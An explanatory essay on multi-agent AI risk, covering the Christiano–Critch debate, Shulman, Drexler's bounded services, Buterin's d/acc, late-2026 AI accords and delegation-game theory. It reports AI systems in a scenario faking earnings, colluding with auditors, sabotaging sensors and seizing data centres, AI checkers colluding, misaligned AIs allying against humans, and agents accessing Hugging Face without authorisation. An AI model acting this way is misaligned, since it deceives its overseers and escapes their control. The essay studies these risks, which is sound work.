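Christiano thought aligned firms could care for people and still survive against firms that don't, because the cost of caring would be so small. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while Ruth reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Even that estimate may be too pessimistic. If wealth's growth rate is proportional to the fraction of income saved, Ruth's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and her share falls by only 31%. On either estimate, she ends up thousands of times richer and can afford clean air. Christiano added that taxes typically move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

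He thought competition was more likely to hurt people through insecure property, or through war between blocs that save at different rates. If the danger was war, he wanted to discuss treaties that might prevent it.

The calculation assumes that Ruth owns something and gets to keep it, so it doesn't apply to someone who owns no shares. When Critch mentioned that many workers already feel used by their employers, Christiano called this an important complaint about whom the economy serves, but separate from the question of why firms would fail their own shareholders. His argument is therefore weaker against gradual disempowerment, in which most people lose their wages and may have little else.

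It also doesn't fully resolve the example of the hundred firms. None of them used its resources against its own shareholders, yet all of them ended up worse off. The agents or their owners have to reach an agreement to avoid that result.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them, and its automated companies make that culture rich enough to threaten the other. The other culture then lets a similar group develop to keep up. In this scenario the AI is aligned with the people using it, but those people don't mind whether humanity survives.

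Christiano asked why such a group would beat people who cared about human welfare but also invested for the future. Critch answered that the others would copy the group or invest in it because that would be the easiest way to gain influence. Christiano pointed out that this assumes the group is already ahead. He also doubted that American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate with each other better than America and China do, since a firm that gave its methods away to foreign rivals would lose money.

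Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it, and that the parts of a company that became good at such deals would tend to be the fast, simple ones with the least regard for people. Those parts would gradually take over the company. His reply makes it plausible that automated companies would get rich together, but it doesn't really explain why aligned ones would stop handing the money to their owners.

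### Honest advice in a race

Aligned AI might also help people reach the agreements that Critch thinks are missing. One commenter asked why the automated executives wouldn't each foresee the problem, propose a plan to their boards and take it to the other companies. Kosoy suggested that people could ask their aligned but uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one. The uncooperative systems would even have a reason to change themselves if they thought their peers might do the same. She thought the matter needed more research.

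Carl Shulman, another researcher, applied the argument to governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China had over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their advisers were superintelligent and honest, they would tell leaders that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, pay a lot for it and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought this was more like avoiding nuclear war, which leaders do out of self-interest, than like climate policy. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

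But good advice is not the same as an enforceable agreement. Suppose two governments each value the future at 100 if neither races to build more powerful AI. A government that races alone raises its own value to 120 and cuts the other's to 70. If both race, neither gains an edge, and the value stays at 100 for each. Each government that races also adds a separate chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. An honest adviser can work out the expected values:

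| Chance of catastrophe from each racer | Race alone | Hold back while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 63 | 81 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 25% | 90 | 52.5 | 56.25 | Do the same as the other |
| 40% | 72 | 42 | 36 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

If both hold back, each gets 100. When the chance is 40%, the advisers only have to tell the truth. When it is 25%, each government will hold back if it is sure the other will too, so the advisers also have to find a way for each side to check. When it is 10%, both governments race and each ends up with 81 instead of 100, even though nobody has lied to them or made a mistake. The governments then need a penalty for racing. A penalty of more than 8 keeps an agreement stable once they have it, and one of more than 18 makes each hold back even if it expects the other to race.

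Shulman had in mind the case in the bottom row, where annihilation is close and obvious. He granted that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

The best answer to the problem of enforcement is that aligned systems could make it much easier by inspecting data centres, detecting cheating and drafting terms that people would never have thought of. Governments already have legal authority over their companies and the force to back it up, so the hard part is getting two great powers to accept each other's inspectors. Honest advisers might not stop people who knowingly choose to race, but they would at least stop those who race because they have underestimated the danger. Christiano never claimed much more than this. He told Critch that many extinction risks from AI go beyond intent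 alignment, but that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web.

One commenter described how a war could start without reckless leaders or badly misaligned AI systems. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are well-intentioned but bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to automatic retaliation and sincerely but wrongly assure their leaders that this is safe. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to systems so bad at forecasting a catastrophe. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they were good at this too. People might find out in time only if someone had already researched how AI systems bargain.

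Shulman also thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI. This seems right, and it limits what he can expect from aligned advisers, because a race between developers to build the first superintelligence may determine whether any such advisers exist.

In 2021, Critch asked Shulman for a percentage and gave his own estimates. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other into giving up control of their technology this century, until humanity died out against its will. He put at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. He wrote that both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pushing to regulate the industry. By 2024 he was giving 50% to a similar kind of extinction. Either he had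 become much more worried, or his actual estimate in 2021 was well above 10%.

### The same events, blamed on the machines

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). ("Outer" alignment is, roughly, the task of giving a system the right objective to train on.) Much of the story resembles the production web. Machine learning systems run factories, design weapons and invest money. The economy booms, and soon nobody understands what the factories are making. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

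The difference is in the systems' goals. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they train the systems on results. Early on, this goes wrong in small ways. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to fake excellent earnings. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city still look cheerful.

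People respond sensibly by penalising the adviser if the fraud later comes to light, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that anyone will ever recognise as trouble. This works for years, and people are healthier and happier by every measure they have. People also train watchdog systems to warn them, but a watchdog trained to find alarming stories always finds one, and eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones.

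In the end the machines satisfy their objective perfectly by taking over the sensors. They seize the data centres, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano said all of them. The system that builds the sensors deliberately leaves weaknesses in them for attackers who will help keep up appearances, which its owners don't want in any sense. Aligned watchdogs would honestly explain how the sensors were likely to fail and which policies might prevent it. He said explicitly that no machine in the story is trying to help people and failing because of the others.

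He also conceded that one could point to other causes, such as people's failure to foresee the outcome and make a deal to avoid it, or the lack of wiser institutions or a competent world government. His characters keep going partly because they fear falling behind China, which is very close to Critch's explanation of why nobody stops.

If every machine told its owner everything it knew, Christiano's disaster would not happen, because somebody would hear about the sensors. In Critch's story, the boards can't find out whether their companies are serving them or merely appeasing them. If their machines told them, they would have a much better chance of acting in time, though they might still be unable to agree on what to do. Both disasters seem to depend on misalignment, and Critch's on a failure to cooperate as well.

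Like Critch's, this is a story, and Christiano didn't present it as his forecast. In the story, alignment is harder, society copes better, and the result is worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that real life would be messier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and people yelling at each other while institutions broke down. The story takes about three years to go from a slightly weird world to the end, while he guessed it would take between three and thirty. He thought a slower pace would make the story much less frightening, since people would have time to solve the problems.

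Later that year he told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that people succeed, and he thought the loss would be close to 100% if they definitely failed as badly as possible. He called misalignment one of the worst things that could happen, but said it accounted for a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

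### Where the next researcher should go

Shah found both stories plausible and very similar, though Critch presented the disaster as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented it as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought both failures made the story more plausible, and that it would no longer be very likely if people eliminated either one or made it much less severe. Critch agreed.

Showing that one failure is necessary for disaster therefore doesn't settle which to work on. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of failing, coordination has a 40% chance, and disaster happens only if both fail. If the two are independent, the risk is 20%. Cutting either chance by a tenth, to 45% or 36%, lowers the risk to 18%. The choice depends on how much of each problem one more person can solve.

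Shah's best guess was that intent alignment was the better choice for technical research at the time, all else equal. He gave no detailed argument and referred readers to the exchange between Christiano and Critch. He also thought the choice mattered much less than which subject a person found more interesting, and Critch emphatically agreed. Shah later told Critch that their conversations had persuaded him the question wasn't especially important to answer.

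Christiano gives the fullest available case for aligning each system first. He argued that few people were working on alignment, so a few more would make a large proportional difference. Research fields also grow slowly, and AI might advance too quickly for people to start once the problem became urgent. He also thought that reasonably aligned AI systems would coordinate much as people do, so he expected to learn more from studying existing institutions than from the technical fields Critch recommended. Those fields include computational social choice (the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences) and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shulman thought that aligned systems could do much of this technical work once they were capable enough.

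Christiano did not oppose work on coordination in general. He told Critch that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and he was happy for others to work on that.

Critch thought the next capable researcher should study how AI-assisted companies and countries will bargain, because large technology firms would pay for alignment anyway. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to change fields, and complained that people kept hearing him as saying they should. He wondered whether to ask people to work on both instead. Christiano answered that telling newcomers not to work on alignment sounds rather similar to telling everyone not to.

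The dispute was about where one more researcher should work in 2021, and neither side's answer automatically applies in 2026. Both answers depend on how many people already work on each problem, and on whether Christiano is right that we can learn most of what matters about AI coordination by studying people. The disagreement over this second point has stayed more relevant, because AI systems can copy themselves and perhaps read each other's code, which human negotiators cannot do.

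### Would unaligned superintelligences leave people out?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns what happens if nobody manages to align any AI system. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion and rejects the hope that having many misaligned systems would help. The reasoning behind this hope is that a superintelligence has no more loyalty to other superintelligences than to people, so if people put the machines into situations where each has to betray somebody, the victim will sometimes be another machine. People would act first and choose the conditions, so they could improve those odds, keep some control, and collect a good deal of what the machines produce.

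Rival AI systems with no loyalty to each other can still make a deal. Suppose two equally matched systems could fight over resources worth 100, and the war would destroy 30. Each can expect 35 from fighting and 50 from an even split, so they split. A system would give people a share in return for help if they could tip the war in its favour, but otherwise it gains nothing by doing so.

Two AI systems that would each betray the other need some reason to trust a deal between them. The essay describes two familiar answers as plausible enough. One is that each system inspects the other's code to check that it will keep the deal. The other comes from *logical decision theories*, on which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that similar agents are also running. Two such agents may each see that if it cooperates, the other will too, even if they never communicate.

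The argument assumes that none of the powerful systems cares much about people, because one that did would bargain on their behalf, and even a small share of the world's resources might keep everyone alive. It therefore gives no reason to expect disaster in a world where some superintelligences are aligned and others aren't. It also assumes that the systems can communicate, or predict each other very well, before people can intervene.

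People must also have little to offer the machines. At first they own the data centres, and they could promise a share of the future to any machine that informed on the others. But a machine might doubt that people would hand over much. People would have even more reason to doubt the machine, because it would be growing stronger every month and might not want to keep the deal a year later. If the machines are clever enough, people may also be unable to tell which one is telling the truth.

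The weakest premise is probably that the machines could trust each other. Modern AI systems consist largely of learned numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret, so reading a rival's code may reveal little about what it will do. A machine could also show its rival one program and run another. People who control the hardware might be better placed to inspect the machines than the machines are to inspect each other. The best reply is that the argument is about superintelligences, which might be able to interpret such systems and verify what is running. Even if so, playing the machines off against each other could work before they become that capable.

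People aren't necessarily safe even if superintelligent machines can't trust each other enough to make a deal. The machines may instead fight a war on Earth, and human survival would then depend on a stalemate or on the machines still needing people for something.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also hard to reconcile with Critch's. Critch fears that systems serving different people will fail to bargain, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems serving nobody to bargain very well. If superintelligences can make binding deals by reading each other's code, aligned ones could presumably do so for their principals, which would give Christiano and Kosoy a good answer to the problem of enforcement. If superintelligences can't make such deals, Christiano and Kosoy lose that answer, and there is much less reason to expect unaligned machines to unite. One could still believe both arguments, for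 instance if AI learns to bargain well only after governments have raced to build it.

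## The case that institutions and a balance of power will suffice

Some people are more hopeful than either Critch or Yudkowsky and Soares. The world already has many powerful parties with conflicting aims and has mostly survived them, because governments sign treaties, engineers agree on standards, and rivals stop each other from taking over. On this view, people can manage a world of many AI systems. Such a world may even be safer than a world with one, since nobody could correct the mistakes of a single dominant system or of whoever ran it.

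### Ozone and the internet

Critch and Krueger describe one version of this as the "optimistic view", without endorsing it. On this view, once people can delegate well to powerful individual systems, they will coordinate by non-technical means, either agreeing never to build prepotent AI or making sure that any they build keeps people alive. If so, nobody urgently needs to work out the technical side of multi/multi delegation in advance.

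The two successes they mention, the internet's technical standards and the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, worked for different reasons. The Internet Engineering Task Force settles standards such as TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data, through "rough consensus and running code". Once most computers follow a standard, no one has to enforce it, because a company that ignored it would cut its own customers off from everybody else's.

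Some coordination between AI systems is like this. Firms whose agents trade with one another will want a common message format and a way to prove whom each agent represents, so they will probably agree on both without a treaty. A message format would help the hundred firms' agents do business faster, but it wouldn't give any firm a reason to give up the 9.8 it makes by harming the rest.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a problem of that harder kind, since each country gained from cheap refrigerants and bore only part of the damage. It worked partly because members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. The hundred firms could similarly agree to refuse to deal with any firm whose agent took the harmful action. If their custom was worth more than 9.8, each firm would do better by holding back. It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs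 and could sell substitutes. Governments also started small, with a 1987 text that only required industrial countries to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and added the full ban in later amendments.

AI has some of these features. The most powerful models need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments can count and withhold them. It is less clear that the most powerful AI has a good substitute. A fridge with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a country that gives up the most powerful AI may lose much of what it wanted from AI. Critch and Krueger ask why people wouldn't instead build very beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. If such AI turned out to be nearly as useful, agreement would be far easier.

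People also had time to react to the damage to the ozone layer. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that one version of a civilisation's technology tends to cause a problem and the next version fixes it, as happened with smog and CFCs. People lived with those problems for years while they worked on them. If the problem is AI that nobody can stop, they may never get to build the next version.

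### Many services instead of one mind

The other hopeful argument relies on AI systems to restrain each other. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a detailed version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. He expected *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, with limits on its purpose, resources and permitted side effects.

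Ruth, for example, would use one service to write the advertisement for her flat, another to check references and a third to read the lease, rather than tell one assistant to make as much as it could from the flat. Each service would stop when it had finished. Other services would develop new services. The collection could eventually do any task, including AI research, without containing any system that had its own plans for the world. This is close to the patchwork AGI of Tomašev and colleagues, but Drexler found it more reassuring than they do.

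It is reassuring partly because the services can check one another. When one proposes a plan, others of similar ability can look for flaws in it, monitor the results when people carry it out, and report problems. The boards in Critch's production web, unsure whom their companies were serving, could ask a different system with no stake in the answer.

Drexler also thought that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, contrary to Critch's example of a board that stops meeting its automated chief executive to save time. A trading firm would be ruined if it waited for a person to approve each trade. But a decision to build a steelworks takes months anyway, and a system that can pick the best plan can also show the board its best three. This reply is convincing as long as the decision takes months, but in the production web, a board that met every month might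 always be too late.

A more basic difficulty is that some people want more than bounded services. Someone who wants to be richer has good reason to buy an agent that earns money with as little supervision as possible. Drexler anticipated this, writing that people might well build "money-maximizers", which would present particularly difficult problems. The companies in the production web are money-maximizers. Drexler also wrote that services linked together might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it.

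Systems may also exceed their bounds. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents accessed the open-source AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Drexler's model depends on systems staying within bounded tasks, so it needs either a good deal of single-agent alignment or very strong security to confine them.

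### Would the checkers report each other?

Checking also fails if the checkers collude. Drexler argued that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, even among superintelligent systems. A conspiracy usually needs all its members to keep quiet. If five systems review a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. If the five are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice for the same reason, which would lower the chance towards 30%.

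The argument therefore depends on variety among the systems and on keeping them from making private deals. People can promote both by using models from rival developers, limiting what the checkers can send each other, and rewarding a checker for every real flaw it finds. They can also plant bad plans to see which checkers fail to report them. Experiments are needed to show how well these measures work on present models.

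Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that superintelligences might find ways to make deals that people can't see or prevent. If they are right, variety among AI systems would help less, because even very different systems could agree that they have more to gain from each other than from us. Drexler's argument seems strongest for systems that are capable enough to find each other's mistakes but still work under conditions that people set.

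### Making attack expensive

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the case more bluntly in interviews and public debates. If somebody builds a harmful AI system, he argues, larger and better-funded groups will build systems to stop it. A system that specialises in stopping the harmful one should win, because the harmful one also has other tasks. Police forces work on roughly this principle, and criminals rarely take over well-run countries.

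Superior resources may not be enough if the attacker can choose where to strike. Defenders with a hundred times the attacker's resources, spread evenly over a thousand targets, have only a tenth as much at each target as the attacker can bring to one. The defenders' prospects are better if all the targets run the same software, since they can put all their effort into securing that program and send everyone the fix. Protecting people from a biological attack is harder, because vaccines have to be manufactured and physically delivered.

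LeCun's argument also assumes that the defenders' systems do what the defenders want. If most powerful systems were misaligned, there would still be many rival systems, but defenders could rely on few of them to stop the harmful ones.

In *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin (2025) treats the advantage of attack over defence as something people can change. He argues that they should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority. He thinks a balance of power depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Many independent groups can live side by side when defence is easy, but when attack is easy they are likely to fight until the strongest rules everyone.

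His defences match the ways AI might take over the world: secure software if it hacks our computers, protection from disease if it creates a plague, and better tools for judging information if it tries to persuade us or set us against each other. He imagines a pandemic in 2042, when buildings filter their air and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. Only 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask or stay at home, but this is enough.

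Invented figures can show why. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters that halve transmission would reduce this to 1.5. Without filters, if 60% of infected people passed the virus to nobody, it would be 1.2. The epidemic still grows in both cases. Together, the two measures reduce the figure to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out without any government taking command, even if nearly half the public ignores the advice.

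Buterin argues against relying on one powerful protector because the protector may be the source of the danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. When many groups can test the air and publish what they find, an official mistake does less damage.

But a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, could study the plans for the filters and look for whatever the defenders had left out. Defenders with AI of similar ability might find the gap first, so they would need to keep up. This is a reason to put defensive work first, but it doesn't show that defence will win.

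Defence and mutual checking also help much less when nobody is attacking. Each of the hundred firms would expose a rival that broke into its computers, but has no reason to expose a practice that it also profits from. In one version of the production web, the companies win people over with free houses, and secure software and clean air would not have helped much against that. A balance of power mainly addresses the fear that one system or state will seize control, whereas Critch mainly fears harm that many parties cause together.

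### Buying time

For Buterin, the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay was that people won't finish building their defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they will also have to slow the dangerous work down, and he offered two ways to do so.

One is legal liability, which would make those who use, supply or develop AI pay for the harm it does. He would consider extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over on the way to a catastrophe. This would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security, though it sounds hard on the victims of hacking. Liability also does not depend on technical details that soon go out of date. SB-1047, a bill proposed in California, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but not long afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a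 leading model for about $6 million. The weakness of liability is that in failures like the neurologist's bill there may be no obvious defendant, and after an extinction nobody would be able to sue.

The other idea is a way to pause AI hardware. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In an emergency, withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The signatures would authorise either every device or none, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. He thinks a year of serious preparation could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

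The scheme is clever, partly because governments would have to agree on it only once, before an emergency. After that, any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by doing nothing. But this would also give each body power over the whole AI industry, which seems at odds with a programme for spreading power out. Governments would also have to reach the initial agreement on the chips while, by Buterin's own account, the world is becoming less cooperative. He calls both ideas temporary stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

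### What governments and companies agreed in late 2026

Recent events are a modest test of how fast people can coordinate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman promised to match this. Each company could do that without waiting for anyone else, which made it easier than slowing down together.

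On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. None of these four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts points out that it has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

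When the companies met officials again on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the standards will be in place less than seven months after the July break-in at Hugging Face, much faster than the fourteen years it took to get the Montreal Protocol.

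They also agreed to much less. Companies that didn't sign face no penalty like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders. The four layers cover each company's own models, but under them no one is responsible for checking how different companies' models affect each other. Critch worried about this kind of gap between companies. The signatories did promise to meet regularly, which gives them somewhere to raise such problems.

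Baker Botts reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability law can hold such companies to account. If it can, part of Buterin's plan would need no new legislation.

The United States and China have made a start too. In late September they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments confirming this. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps resemble the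 internet standards in that they serve each side's own interests. Neither country wants to mistake an accident for an attack, so both have a reason to keep the channel working.

Restraint has gone less well. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Chips are the obvious target for a treaty, but for now the United States is using them to compete. Buterin had complained that export controls come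 with the attitude that "we trust our side, but not the other side".

Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For the promise to help much, an officer would need the time and information to refuse, rather than only carrying out standing orders as in Critch's story of the false alarm.

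An optimist can fairly say that a few months is too short a test. Governments' first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed them to little more than research and sharing information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments took another twenty-eight months to agree to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and luckily the damage was still reversible by then.

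## Whether agents that each obey their principal can still harm everyone

Christiano conceded to Critch that aligned AI systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. How much this matters depends on how badly a group of obedient agents can do, and on whether the agents or their principals can easily fix the problem. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact answers in simple cases. Researchers have also begun testing language models in the same situations.

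### Two cars on a narrow road

Agents can fail together even if they all have the same goal. Suppose two self-driving cars are heading towards each other on a narrow road and can't communicate. Each car's only goal is to avoid a crash. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

The shared goal gives neither car a reason to prefer one side. If each chooses at random, they crash half the time, so if a crash causes a loss of L, the expected loss is L/2. Raising L can make this loss as large as we like, but it doesn't help the cars choose a side, because the two safe outcomes remain equally good.

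Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) staged a similar clash between language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers created the clash deliberately and the models are old, so we can't tell from this how often it would happen on real roads. But each copy followed the rules it had learned, and would probably have done well among others that had learned the same ones.

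This problem is easy to solve if the agents can talk. One car announces which side it will take and the other follows, and neither has any reason to lie or disobey. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect such failures to become rarer as AI gets better at communicating, except where there is no time for messages or sending them takes too many resources. The car example shows that identical goals do not guarantee a good result, but it only weakly supports Critch, who is mainly worried about agents whose principals want different things.

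### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models that harder case mathematically. (Lewis Hammond also worked on the survey.) In a *delegation game*, every principal has one agent, and the agents make all the choices. It is a failure of *control* when an agent doesn't act as its principal would like, and a failure of *cooperation* when the agents do but still reach a poor result together.

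In their example, two cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach. One car's results are therefore:

| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the motorway | 3 | 6 |
| Takes the beach road | 2 | 0 |

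Suppose the passengers value the journeys in the same way. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If a coin toss decided which car went by the beach, each passenger would get 4 on average. Each car has done the best it could for its passenger acting separately, but both passengers are worse off than they needed to be. If one passenger had wanted the sea view and her car had taken the motorway anyway, that would be a failure of control.

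Sourbut and colleagues split control and cooperation again, according to what the agents prefer and how good they are at getting it. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after rescaling both so that the units don't matter. It is 1 if the preferences are the same and 0 if they are exact opposites.
- *Individual capability* is how well an agent does, given what the others are doing. If its options would earn it anything from 0 to 10 and it earns 8, its capability is 0.8.
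- *Collective alignment* is how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, measured by the average payoff. It is 1 if they all have the same preferences.
- *Collective capability* is how much the agents improve on the worst result that self-interested choices could leave them with. For the two cars this is 3, and the best possible average is 4, so a pair that averaged 3.5 would score 0.5.

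The four measures are independent, meaning a game can have any combination of their values. An engineer could therefore raise individual alignment all the way to 1 without improving collective capability.

Two agents that each obey their principal can still leave both principals much worse off. Suppose each agent can cooperate or grab. If both cooperate, each principal gets 98. If only one grabs, its principal gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both grab, each principal gets 1. Grabbing gets an agent's principal 2 more if the other agent cooperates and 1 more if it grabs, so two obedient and competent agents both grab, and their principals get 1 each instead of 98. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs. This can happen even if the game has only one *equilibrium*, meaning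 a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

They also prove that the loss can be nearly this large when the agents' interests are almost identical. This happens in a game called the traveller's dilemma, in which two agents each name a price from $2 to $100. If the prices match, both agents receive that amount. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the agent who named it and minus $2 for the other. Their payments never differ by more than $4, so they have almost the same interest in naming high prices. But if both plan to name $100, either can get $101 by naming $99 instead. The other can then do better by naming $98, and so on until both name $2.

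These are proofs that such games exist, and they leave open how many real situations resemble them. The main theorem of the paper approaches the matter from the other side, by setting a limit on how much the principals can lose. The limit adds up losses from misaligned agents, from individual mistakes and from poor cooperation, plus a term for agents that weigh the principals' interests on different scales. If control is perfect and the scales match, it reduces to

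*loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium average)*

For the two cars with no collective capability, the formula gives (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is what they lose by both taking the motorway. Christiano's view is consistent with this formula, because the loss would shrink towards zero if aligned systems turned out to be very good at cooperating. The theorem only rules out assuming that being aligned is enough to make them good at it.

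Perfect scores for alignment and capability guarantee only a *Pareto-optimal* result, which means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If Ruth's and Amir's agents agree on a rent that leaves Amir barely better off than if he had stayed where he was, that result can be Pareto-optimal. The principals get the highest total welfare only if the agents measure welfare on the same scales as they do. If Ruth's agent counts every pound as ten times as important as Amir's agent does, two agents that maximise their combined score will mostly serve Ruth.

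The paper also bears on Critch's point that small flaws can ruin the result over many decisions. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, agents with arbitrarily small imperfections can fall from the best possible result almost to the worst. They add that in many games such imperfections do much less harm. Whether Critch is right about the economy therefore depends on which kind of game its companies are playing.

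When Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each, improving any of the four measures helped the principals. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. This result gives Christiano only limited support, since "alignment" here includes how far the agents' interests agree with one another. If Ruth and Amir both want the better half of a bargain, making their agents more loyal doesn't bring those interests closer.

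The model also assumes that principals never step in, so it leaves out safeguards such as a board's power to overrule its automated chief executive. But it leaves out outsiders too, so harm to the neighbours of Ruth's flat, however severe, would not affect the measured loss.

### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to work together. The two cars on the narrow road show *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes war and much smaller failures. If every AI assistant reserved a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could decide later, hardly anyone could get a table. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, as when two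 sellers keep their prices high.

More capable AI should reduce miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that it may worsen conflict and collusion. For example, a more capable assistant would reserve the tables faster.

The paper describes seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Two of them are about trust. With *information asymmetries*, one party knows something that the other can't check. The owner of a good used car may be unable to prove its quality, so a sale that would have suited both sides falls through. Problems of *commitment and trust* arise when agents can't rely on each other's promises. A device that made promises binding would help, but it would also make threats binding. The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. If it had gone off by mistake, people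 would have had little chance to stop it.

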